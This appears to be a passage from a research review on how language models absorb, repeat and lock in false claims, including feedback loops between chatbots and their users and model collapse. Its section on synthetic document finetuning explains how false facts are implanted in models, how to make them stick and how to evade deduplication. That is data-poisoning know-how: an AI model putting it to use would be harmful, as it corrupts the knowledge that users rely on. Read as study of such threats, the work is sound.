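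Commercial chatbots repeat the most common answers far more often than word frequency would predict. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 105 models requests such as "Name a tree" in 96 categories, eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1. *Oak* made up 95 percent of the answers about trees. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 63 percent of the total, compared with 12 percent if the models had drawn from the same set of answers in proportion to word frequency. Parikh also compared successive versions of open models and found that the largest single shift towards the common answers came from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example replies.

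Parikh's results complicate the equation because the models concentrated on one answer, but that answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. Something similar may happen with competing facts, so a false date might become the models' preferred answer even when most of the corpus gives the true one. But this census can't be used to estimate *s* for factual claims. "Name a tree" has many correct answers, and the frequency of the word *oak* is only a rough guide to how often text offers it as an example of a tree.

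It does show that models from different companies do little to corroborate one another. Parikh split the panel into 87 models from major labs and 18 others, mostly small or persona-tuned, and the two groups had the same most common answer in 82 of 96 categories. When models gave a different answer, they tended to agree on the runner-up as well. For condiments, *mustard* made up 91 percent of the answers other than *ketchup*. If factual errors cluster in this way, a second chatbot that confirms 1862 adds much less evidence than a second historian would.

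### How often a claim must appear

The equation includes only shares, but a model also needs to see a claim often enough to learn it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked new facts in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The probability the model gave a fact jumped each time a training batch contained it, then fell until it appeared again. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and found that it gained some facts and lost others throughout pretraining. A claim repeated in a steady supply of pages therefore has an advantage over one that appears on a single good page.

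*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) measured the effect of repetition by inserting invented facts into the training text of 360-million-parameter models at different rates, then testing the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures, more slowly after that, and levelled off at around 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in natural text, too, the frequency of a fact in the corpus strongly predicted whether the model could recall it.

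In the Port Ellery case, a small model would probably not retain the true date from a single page. A dozen rewordings of the false date might not do much better, but a few hundred might. People seldom write hundreds of texts about a minor lighthouse, but a language model could generate that many travel pages. The levelling-off limits the false date's advantage, since the thousandth repetition adds little. However, these experiments mostly measured how well a model learns a fact, not which of two contradictory versions prevails.

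### Contradictory documents

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random, while in others every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. He then measured how much probability the model gave to the right solution compared with all the wrong ones his error generator could produce. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent.

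Training favoured the right solution slightly when the errors were random, and not at all when they followed a consistent rule that a model could learn. In a model with 86 million parameters, the right solution scored 59.0 percent against random errors and 48.8 percent against the consistent false rule, or 49.3 percent when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. In larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, it scored between 54 and 57 percent against random errors and between 49 and 51 percent against the consistent rule. One exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication. The right solution had some advantage over that rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements.

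The difference grew when errors outnumbered right solutions. With four different random errors for each right solution, the model gave the right one 36.1 percent of the probability, compared with the 20 percent it would have received from frequency alone. When the errors followed the consistent rule, the model's preference depended mostly on frequency. It ranked the false solution higher in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions were false, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent were false.

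Those two figures give a rough estimate of *f*. If software always published the higher-ranked solution, they would correspond to *s* values of about 2.3 and 1.6, on either side of the 2 in the illustration. The comparison is loose because ranking two finished solutions differs from writing one, and the solutions involve mathematical rules rather than dates. But the results support the earlier distinction between varied errors and a repeated one, and pages that all repeat 1862 look more like Krestnikov's consistent rule.

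More pretraining does not reliably teach a model to tell truth from plausibility either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers put obviously true or false claims in a model's prompt, then tested it on surprising truths and common misconceptions, which it would get wrong if it relied on what sounds true. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility, and did not steadily improve.

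### Facts implanted through generated documents

Synthetic document finetuning is the closest laboratory counterpart to a web full of generated pages. Researchers have one model write thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, while others were technical falsehoods or plausible events that had not happened. The main runs used 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each fact.

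The model began to adopt the false claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. It then applied the claims in tasks that did not mention them. For example, after training on documents that gave 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes (it is closer to 350°F), it could use the false figure in code for a smart oven. Claims were easier to implant if they were more plausible to the original model, which suggests that well-known facts are better protected than obscure ones, such as details about a lighthouse.

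Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly a model held an implanted claim, which they call "belief depth", by arguing with the model. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model point out contradictions over four turns of conversation. The implanted claims mostly survived, except for the absurd ones. In a separate test on a smaller model, they looked for a pattern in its internal activity that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths, but could not find one for the most plausible claims.

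Variety in the documents mattered more than realism. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from a wider range of prompts, the model applied the false fact more widely in indirect reasoning. Simple paraphrases were enough for it to repeat the claim when asked directly. A model should therefore absorb a false date more deeply from a mix of hotel pages, quizzes and walking guides than from copies of a single article. The varied texts are also harder to remove by deduplication.

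Language models hold false claims more firmly when they learn them in training than when they read them in a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact, with a model trained to accept false facts listed in its prompt. The prompt method worked better than giving an ordinary model the claim, but the model abandoned the false facts when repeatedly challenged, while the models trained on documents were more resistant. A chatbot may therefore be easier to argue out of a false claim it found in a search result than out of one it learned in training.

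These experiments use far more text about one claim than the web would contain about a minor fact, and they train finished models further instead of mixing the documents into pretraining. They show that generated documents can firmly establish a false claim in a model, but they don't measure how many stray pages in a corpus of trillions of tokens it would take.

### Source reliability and warning labels

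A human reader might resist a repeated claim by considering its source, and language models develop some similar preferences. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that models trained on conflicting texts tended to learn the version written in the style of a newspaper or scientific report. The researchers' explanation is that such texts agree more often with the rest of the training data, so models learn to favour the features that go with agreement. They supported this with experiments that varied how often texts with an artificial feature agreed with other texts. The mechanism would help in a mostly accurate corpus, but if most pages about a subject repeat the same error, it could lead models to favour the kinds of page that repeat it.

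Apparent authority had a weaker effect when Slocum and colleagues varied the people and institutions in their generated documents. Using well-known names, invented names or no names made no clear difference to how well the model learned the false fact. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced learning somewhat, but it also made many documents more generic. Unlike in the formality experiments, these documents all supported the same side, so there were no conflicting claims for credibility to help settle.

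Language models have similar limitations when they read sources in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting statements and found that they favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's statement reversed the preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, found no model that consistently trusted the reliable source when sources disagreed. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave its accuracy as 0 percent, whereas a Bayesian would have moved away. All three papers studied how models read prompts, not how they learn in training, so they apply mainly to the fast route through retrieval, where a few rewordings of one false page could outweigh a better source.

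Labelling a claim as false may not stop a model from learning it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every generated document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another version also listed the specific errors. Both notices weakened the model's belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in plausible ones. The model easily recognised that the documents were false when asked about them, but it did not seem to use that ability during training.

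*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) found a similar result with computer code. A model trained on insecure code with warnings not to use it produced insecure code in 76.7 percent of tests. Training on the code without warnings raised this to 83.3 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every output from the model trained with warnings also included the warning.

Neither result shows that debunking backfires. Slocum and colleagues' documents argued for the false claim at length beneath a short notice, while a good correction gives the true claim and the reasons for it. But a model may still learn a rumour from a page that reproduces it in full under the heading "False". The researchers did prevent learning by training the model on conversations that opened with instructions to act as if the false claims were true. When they removed those instructions, the model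 no longer asserted the claims. Web pages rarely come with such instructions.

### What correction, tuning and reasoning repair

A language model can repeat a false claim from real misinformation without always repeating its original wording. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on Facebook posts falsely claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire offences of all kinds and charged 24 over fires they were suspected of lighting deliberately. The posts made up 1.76 percent of the training text. After training, the model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure of 183.

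Tian and Rizoiu changed the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts misled the model. Passages with the correct number, 24, but the phrase "arrests for arson" led the model to assert arrests in 58.3 percent of its answers, while passages with the inflated number but accurate wording never did. Anyone measuring lock-in by counting exact matches would therefore miss a false claim that persisted with different numbers.

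Waiting for a false claim to fade may not work either. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught Qwen models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then trained them for 2,048 more steps on text that did not mention the affected countries. The number of false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements restored the right answers. The fresh share that matters for Port Ellery is therefore the share of text about the lighthouse that gives the true date. Fresh text about other harbours, however much is added, may not correct the error.

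Even direct correction could be incomplete. When the false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training text, the corrected models ranked the right capital higher in at least 96.4 percent of comparisons. But a guessing game that relied on their yes-or-no answers about the same capitals reached the right one only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that had received the same correction without first learning the falsehoods scored 88.4 percent. When the false statements had appeared beside true ones, as they usually would on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7 percent.

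Extra reasoning time helped little. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and told it to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. Up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently reduce its false answers. The model switched between the true and false claims in at most about 10 percent of its reasoning, and when the false claim was plausible, it usually switched from the true one to the false one. The researchers suggest that current training may not reward models for questioning what they have learned, which future training could change. A model reasoning without search can also draw only on its own memory. A chatbot that can search for the harbour ledger has a better chance of catching a false claim, provided it finds the ledger before the travel pages.

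## Mathematical models of AI systems trained on beliefs they influence

The basic retraining equation left out people who ask a chatbot before they write a page themselves. Three recent mathematical models include these people, who learn from an AI system while it learns from them. The models predict persistent errors under different conditions, mostly because their assumptions about evidence and amplification differ.

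### Averaging neighbours' beliefs

The oldest part of this work is DeGroot learning, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Each person repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of their own belief and those of their neighbours:

*pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *Tᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*(*t*)

Here *pᵢ*(*t*) is person *i*'s belief in round *t*, and *Tᵢⱼ* is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*. Each person's weights add up to one.

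Suppose Ruth thinks the Port Ellery lighthouse dates from 1860 and Sam thinks 1880. Ruth gives her own belief a weight of three quarters and Sam's a quarter, while Sam weights the two equally. After one round of averaging, Ruth believes 1865 and Sam 1870, and with repeated rounds they eventually agree on about 1866.7. Ruth's first guess has a weight of two thirds in that consensus because she gives Sam's belief less weight than he gives hers. If both guesses were equally reliable, the best estimate would have been 1870.

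In DeGroot learning, Ruth averages in Sam's second estimate, which already contains her first one, and so counts her own estimate again as if it were new information. A Bayesian sharer would notice the repetition. Ignoring it keeps the mathematics simple, and under mild conditions on who listens to whom, everyone ends up with the same belief.

### An AI that learns from the average

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI system to a DeGroot network. Each person receives one unbiased but noisy signal about an unknown quantity at the start, and no evidence after that. In every later round the AI's output *g* and people's beliefs change as follows:

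*g*(*t* + 1) = ρ *g*(*t*) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ *wᵢ* *pᵢ*(*t*)

*pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ *Tᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*(*t*) + βᵢ *g*(*t*)

The training weight *wᵢ* (α in the paper) is person *i*'s share of the training data, and βᵢ is how much that person relies on the AI. When ρ is high, the AI mostly keeps its previous output, so it changes slowly. The learning gap is the distance between the final consensus and the simple average of all the original signals, which is the best estimate they allow. The AI improves learning if it narrows this gap.

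The main results concern a population split into a majority and a minority, in which people are more likely to have links within their own group. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, it holds two thirds of the signals and should therefore have two thirds of the influence. If links are also five times as likely within groups as between them, Acemoglu and colleagues' formula gives the majority 76 percent of the influence without an AI, because its members mostly hear their own group's views repeated.

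The next case adds an AI whose training data represents the two groups in exact proportion to their size. The minority takes half of its beliefs from the AI, and the majority practically ignores it. If the AI updates quickly, with ρ = 0.1, the majority's influence rises to about 80 percent, so learning gets worse. If it updates slowly, with ρ = 0.9, the majority's influence falls to about 75 percent, and learning is slightly better than with no AI.

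The fast AI does harm because it passes the majority's views to the minority, which then gives less weight to its own views, while the majority gives the minority's views no more weight than before. The slow AI also passes on the majority's views, but its output preserves an average of what everyone believed before they started talking, which gives each group its proper weight.

Acemoglu and colleagues' central theorem addresses whether any fixed training weights would narrow the gap across a whole range of such situations, since a developer rarely knows exactly how segregated a society is or who relies on its product. They find that a range of weights works in all of these situations when ρ is above a certain threshold, but practically none do when it is below. They prove that the threshold is at least one half, so practically no fixed weights work in every situation for an AI that replaces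 more than half of its output each round.

The test is demanding because the situations include every combination of reliance on the AI and some extremely segregated networks. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, links within groups must in some cases be more than 40 times as likely as links between them. The theorem does not show that a fast AI makes learning worse in any particular society, and weights tuned to one society could still improve learning there.

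Weighting the training data towards one group has predictable effects only in some cases. When both groups rely on the AI equally, the consensus lies between the one people would have reached without the AI and the one implied by the training weights. Training data that greatly overrepresents the majority therefore makes learning worse, especially as segregation increases. In the example, this holds when the majority supplies more than 80 percent of the data. When people rely little on the AI, overrepresenting the minority helps only if segregation is moderate. It overcorrects in a well-mixed society and gives the minority's views too much influence in a very segregated one.

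Whether an AI counts as fast depends on how long a round lasts. If people exchange views daily and a developer retrains its model twice a year, the AI is very slow. A chatbot that reads the live web is much faster. Slowness helps in this mathematical model because the best information arrives at the start. If historians kept finding new documents about the lighthouse, a slow AI would also take longer to give the right date.

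### One aggregator or several

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one general AI with several specialised ones. The model now has two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. Each specialised AI, or local aggregator, trains only on the informed group's beliefs about its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. A local aggregator could also be a newspaper or a professional body.

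Local aggregators improve learning on both topics, whatever their speed. In the same example, suppose the true answer to each question is 1 and uninformed people start at 0. Without an aggregator, the consensus is 0.76 on the majority's topic and 0.24 on the minority's. With ρ = 0.5, these values rise to 0.91 and 0.68 if each informed group relies on its aggregator for 40 percent of its beliefs and the other group relies on that aggregator for 20 percent.

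A single global AI with one set of training weights cannot match this on both topics. It divides influence between the groups the same way on both, so the two consensus values always add up to 1 and raising one lowers the other. The local aggregators' values add up to more than 1, so replacing them with the global AI must worsen the consensus on at least one topic.

Much of this advantage comes from the set-up. An uninformed person's 0 counts as an opinion rather than "I don't know", so any extra weight on the informed group helps. Somebody must also know which group is informed. A tool trained on the harbour archive would meet that condition for Port Ellery, but the builders of a web-scale corpus would have to identify the equivalent of that archive for millions of subjects.

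### Distortion that passes between people and AI

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask whether errors die out or grow when an AI retrains on what people say. They define distortion as the distance between a set of beliefs and the truth. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Their model starts with a network of people, but they show that its long-run stability depends on two numbers, the average distortion in society (*e*) and the distortion in the AI's output (*q*).

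*e*(*t* + 1) = *m* *e*(*t*) + *b* *q*(*t*)

*q*(*t* + 1) = γ *q*(*t*) + (1 − γ) *e*(*t*)

*m* = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and *b* = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Share of distortion that people remove each round by checking or forgetting |
| μ | Share of people's information that comes from AI |
| α | Social amplification, the factor by which distortion grows as people pass it on |
| κ | Share of the AI's distortion that a filter removes before it reaches people |
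| γ | Share of old data in each round of retraining |

The stability condition follows from the case where society and the AI both have distortion *d*. The AI's next value is an average of the two, so it stays at *d*. Society's next value is (*m* + *b*)*d*, so its distortion falls if *m* + *b* is below 1 and rises if *m* + *b* is above 1. The AI's distortion then gradually moves in the same direction.

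The general proof uses the growth factors of the two equations, which are the solutions of λ² − (*m* + γ)λ + *m*γ − *b*(1 − γ) = 0. (Here λ is not the virality weight.) At λ = 1 the left side equals (1 − γ)(1 − *m* − *b*). For any γ below 1, the larger growth factor therefore passes through 1 exactly when *m* + *b* does, so the condition does not depend on γ.

For example, suppose people remove 10 percent of distortion each round (δ = 0.1), get 40 percent of their information from AI (μ = 0.4) and amplify distortion by a factor of 1.4 (α = 1.4). Then *m* = 0.9 × 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.756. Without a filter, *b* = 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the sum is 1.116, so distortion grows. A filter must remove about 32 percent of the AI's distortion to bring *b* below 0.244 and the sum below 1.

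The share of old data changes only the speed:

| Share of old data γ | Without a filter, distortion doubles in | With half the AI's distortion filtered, it halves in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 rounds | 15 rounds |
| 0.9 | 23 rounds | 35 rounds |
| 0.99 | 155 rounds | 272 rounds |

Old data offers no lasting protection in these equations because it carries the previous AI's distortion, rather than being an archive of text from before the problem began. It can only delay the outcome. Bos and Bosi do not consider a small change to the model, in which some of the training data is free of distortion. If half of the training data is old data, 30 percent comes from society, and the other 20 percent is free of distortion, the system in the example is stable without any filter. Independent evidence in the training data can therefore move the threshold.

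Instability also requires α to be above 1. Without a filter, *m* + *b* equals (1 − δ) times the average of α and 1, weighted by 1 − μ and μ. If α is 1 or less, the sum is at most 1 − δ, which is below 1. The sum can exceed 1 only if (1 − δ)α does too. Since (1 − δ)α is the growth factor in a society without AI, in this model AI can never destabilise a society that was stable without it.

In the example, AI slows the growth of distortion. Distortion grows by about 7 percent a round when AI supplies 40 percent of people's information and γ is 0.5, compared with 26 percent without AI. If AI supplied 60 percent, a filter would need to remove only 8 percent of AI's distortion to stop the growth, and above about 72 percent no filter would be needed. Below about 21 percent, even a perfect filter on AI would not stop the growth, because people would amplify their own errors too strongly.

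Bos and Bosi conclude the opposite, that heavier use of AI calls for stronger filtering. Their formula for the required filtering does rise with μ when (1 − δ)α is below 1, but its value is always negative in that range, which means that no filtering is needed. AI has this stabilizing effect because the model amplifies what people pass on but not what they receive directly from AI. If it amplified both equally, AI's share would not affect the threshold when there is no filter.

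The result therefore depends heavily on α, and the paper gives little reason to expect a value above 1. Its appendix derives the equation for society by assuming that people average one another's beliefs, as in DeGroot learning. Averaging alone gives α = 1, where the system is always stable. Bos and Bosi attribute any further amplification to resharing, ranking algorithms and virality. Those could increase how many people see a claim, but α measures how far beliefs move from the truth.

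Distortion in this model either disappears or grows without limit, except exactly at the threshold. The equations are approximations for beliefs close to the truth, so they stop applying once distortion grows large and don't show where it would stop. Errors can settle at a stable level only if the AI never retrains and its distortion stays constant. In the example, society's distortion would then settle at about 1.5 times the AI's. The retraining AI in the model also makes no new mistakes, unlike a language model that invents a date for a lighthouse.

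The shape of the network matters less than one might expect. When people listen mainly to others like themselves, local errors last longer, but the threshold stays the same. Bos and Bosi find that when most attention goes to a few platforms or accounts, a limited filtering effort works best if it focuses on them.

### Confidence counted twice

In Qiu and colleagues' model, each person measures an unknown quantity every round, with independent random error, and averages the result with their earlier measurements. People also learn from one another, giving more weight to beliefs held with more confidence. Confidence here means precision, the reciprocal of the variance, so a person with twice as many measurements is twice as confident.

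One agent is an AI, and the other *N* − 1 are its users. The AI counts a fraction τ₁ of each user's confidence, and each user counts a fraction τ₂ of the AI's confidence. The paper calls these fractions λ₁ and λ₂. The users don't talk to one another, and they treat the AI's answer as independent evidence.

Suppose there are 100 users, each with one unit of confidence, and both trust values are 0.1. The AI counts a tenth of each user's confidence, for a total of ten units. Each user then counts a tenth of the AI's ten units and gets one unit back. On the first pass, most of that unit is real information from other users, but on later passes users count the same measurements again as if they were new.

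In general, a trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies confidence by (*N* − 1)τ₁τ₂. If this factor is below 1, repeated evidence fades and everyone converges on the truth. Above 1, confidence from repeated evidence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. New measurements therefore count for less and less, and the group settles on a value largely determined by its earliest measurements. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at each of three values of this factor. The runs converged towards the truth at 0.9, did so with too much confidence at 1.0, and all converged on a false value at 1.1.

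The paper calls this a relatively weak condition, since with 100 users both trust values need only exceed 0.1. It also notes that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, so adding users does not automatically push the system over the threshold. Fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from users, could pull the other way too. (The printed theorem refers to each agent's private average, which would always approach the truth. The argument and the simulations concern the combined belief.)

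Any value other than the exact truth counts as "false" here. With 100 users, both trust values at 0.11 and no measurements by the AI itself, the equations imply that the final estimate is effectively an average of about 2,100 early measurements. Its typical error would be about 2 percent of the error in a single measurement, so the group would be far too confident in an estimate that was close to the truth. A large error would require early measurements with a shared bias, but the model assumes they are independent and correct on average. If the first hundred visitors to Port Ellery had all read the same wrong plaque, for example, the same mechanism could preserve a serious mistake.

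### Simulated users and real conversations

To study beliefs that people express in words, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 users and an authority that the users believed to be an expert. In each round, the authority read all 100 belief statements and sent the users a single statement combining them. The users then revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. The four topics came from Reddit's *Change My View* forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. Another model scored each statement on a scale from 0 to 1, with opposite positions at the two ends.

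Users' opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 in all four simulations. Opinions on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have left the US Supreme Court earlier began in two camps, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was close to 0.9. Some users in the simulations switched sides, while others moved to more hedged positions. The researchers report that convergence on extreme views held across eight runs.

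Averaging alone can't explain this, because if the authority had given every opinion equal weight, as in a simple DeGroot network, the group should have ended near 0.5. GPT-4.1-Nano may have favoured the more common view, which would be a form of sharpening, or it may have had its own bias. The simulation does not separate these explanations. The users also received no new evidence, and the topics were largely matters of opinion, so the result shows how agreement can form but not whether a false claim would survive correction.

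Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. The researchers extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure, lineage diversity, is high when two randomly chosen concepts tend to be far apart in the tree. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

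They expected diversity in users' messages to fall over time. For these value-laden concepts, it fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When they included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. The researchers suggest users may have moved some specialised tasks from one model to the other, but they say this would not explain the difference in value-laden concepts. They also suggest diversity may rise as people learn to use chatbots for more purposes.

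The evidence was stronger when they examined three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. They used a regression kink design, which tests for a sudden change in a trend's slope at a known date, assuming that most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three dates. Results for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update were less consistent, and one alternative measure pointed towards an increase.

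They also followed the most active 1 percent of users, allowing for factors such as language and how long each person had used the site. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall in the main measure was just short of significance (*p* = 0.07).

Something may well have changed when the models did, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the cause is unclear. A new version might attract different tasks or encourage different prompts without having learned anything from earlier users. The topics people wrote about are also a poor guide to what they believed. A user who asks about abortion law every day for a school project contributes the same concepts as one whose views have hardened.

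### How the assumptions compare

| | Acemoglu and colleagues | Bos and Bosi | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does new evidence keep arriving? | No, each person gets one signal at the start | Only indirectly, as checking removes a fixed share of distortion | Yes, every agent takes a new measurement each round |
| Does the model assume double counting? | Yes, people average beliefs without tracking their origin | Not of evidence, but it assumes that people amplify distortion | Yes, users treat the AI's answer as independent |
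| What can happen to errors? | They settle in a lasting consensus | They vanish or grow without limit, unless the AI's distortion is constant | They vanish or settle at a false value |
| Has anyone measured the parameters? | The paper has no estimates | The paper has no estimates | WildChat measures diversity, not trust |

Only the model by Qiu and colleagues comes close to lock-in as defined for Port Ellery, because in that model an error persists while evidence for the truth keeps arriving. The consensus in Acemoglu and colleagues' model also lasts, but no evidence arrives that could correct it.

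These three models combine beliefs, distortion or evidence by weighted sums, so they contain no sharpening and no tipping point like the one in Dasaratha and He's model. None of them has two rival claims competing for a majority. The models describe other ways for errors to last, and a real system could combine them with sharpening. For example, people who double-count a chatbot's answers might publish the more common date with growing confidence.

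Testing Qiu and colleagues' condition would require measuring, for the same claims, both how much a chatbot's answer changes what its users later write and how much their writing changes the next model's answer. Testing Bos and Bosi's condition would require measuring whether people's beliefs move further from the truth each time a claim circulates, after accounting for those who check it. Counting shares would not be enough, because a claim can reach more people without making anyone's beliefs less accurate.

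## Retraining on generated text that people or filters have selected

Machine-learning researchers study the retraining loop directly by training each model on the previous model's output. Early experiments used that output without selection. In later ones, people, filters or attackers choose which outputs to keep. This selection is the closest counterpart in training to the endorsements in Dasaratha and He's model.

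### Collapse and the data that prevents it

In their 2024 paper on model collapse, Shumailov and colleagues trained each new model mainly on generated samples and discarded the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that models need not collapse if the original data stay in the corpus and generated data accumulate alongside them.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) reproduced both results with very simple models that predict each word from the two before it. The first model was trained on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later model was trained on the previous one's output, in some runs mixed with fresh sentences from the book. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human text, so a rise in perplexity means the model has become worse.

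| Training text in each round | Rare words left after 12 rounds | Perplexity grew by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| All generated | 20% | 7.7 |
| 10% fresh | 49% | 2.8 |
| 30% fresh | 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 1.3 |
| All past text kept | 100% | 1.3 |

Chance explains nearly all of the lost words. Le predicted the share of rare words in every round to within three percentage points, using only word frequencies and fitting nothing to the results. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) adds that the time simple models take to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original corpus.

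Pretrained models lose less. Le also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small open language model, restarting from its original weights each round. After ten rounds of training on its own output, the model still had 59 percent of the rare words, whereas chance alone would have left 33 percent. This is probably because the original weights kept supplying words that the corpus had lost. *SIGMA* (2026) found only a mild decline over 50 rounds when training always restarted from the same base model.

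The most general positive result so far comes from Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* In their set-up, real and generated data both arrive in every round, nobody can tell them apart, and the corpus keeps everything. If a fraction α of each batch is real, the distance between the model and the true distribution after *t* rounds shrinks at least as fast as

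*t*^−min(*p*, α), up to a logarithmic factor,

where *p* describes how quickly the same kind of model improves on clean data.

After *t* equal batches, the newest one makes up 1/*t* of the corpus. A fraction α of that batch is free of the old error, so adding it cuts the error in the corpus by a fraction α/*t*. Over many rounds, these reductions multiply to about *t*^−α. Progress is therefore guaranteed but slow when real data are scarce. With 10 percent real data, the number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to guarantee that the error halves.

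Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a GPT model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds. The variety of its output fell almost to zero with no real data, but with 10 percent real data the output stayed varied and the model's predictions of human text kept improving. However, the theorem does not directly cover cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise in training.

Other researchers are less optimistic. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) estimated how much generated data can be used before collapse becomes unavoidable in their statistical model. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that small fixed shares are not enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent generated data can stop a model from improving as its corpus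 grows. It also describes the criticism that many catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model that has stopped improving hasn't necessarily got worse, and the loop in Wang and colleagues' theorem never runs out of new real data.

That supply may shrink, because people write the fresh text and, as Le points out, they do less research of their own when they can ask a model. In Le's analysis, which builds on a 1988 model of cultural learning by Alan Rogers, people switch to the chatbot until asking it is only as worthwhile as finding out for themselves. If a right answer is worth 1 and the work of finding it subtracts 0.2, this happens when the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time. A better chatbot would draw more people away from original research, and the share of fresh text would fall until the chatbot's accuracy was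 back down to 80 percent.

A model can also avoid collapse and still get facts wrong. Wang and colleagues show that if the real data have a constant bias, the models converge on the biased distribution. Keeping old text protects against collapse but can preserve old errors. In the retraining equation without sharpening, a true date that starts at 17 percent takes about seven rounds to reach 50 percent if a quarter of each round's text is fresh and each round discards the old text. If the corpus keeps all old text, the same recovery takes about 4,700 rounds when every batch is the size of the first, and about 15 when the corpus doubles every round.

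### How picking changes a model

Midjourney, an image generator, typically shows users four pictures for each prompt, and they choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the chosen pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-step loop to study what happens when later models train on such collections.

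1. The model generates *K* candidates.
2. A person picks one. Each candidate *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), a number for how much people like it, and people pick it with a probability proportional to *e*^*r*(*x*).
3. The next model trains on the picked items.

When *K* is large and the next model learns the picked items perfectly, the probability of each item changes by a simple rule:

new probability of *x* = old probability of *x* × *e*^*r*(*x*) / average of *e*^*r*

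Small preferences compound under this rule. Suppose people score one of two versions of a text 0.1 higher than the other, so that they would choose it 52.5 percent of the time in a direct comparison. Its odds grow by about 10.5 percent per round. If it starts at 20 percent of the output, it reaches 50 percent after about 14 rounds and 95 percent after about 43. When people choose from only two candidates, the change takes roughly twice as long.

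Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of *e*^*r* rises in every round by at least

(*K* − 1)/*K* × variance of *e*^*r* / highest possible *e*^*r*

The average reward therefore keeps rising until every remaining item has the same reward. Eventually, the model produces only the items that people like best, in the same relative proportions as the first model did.

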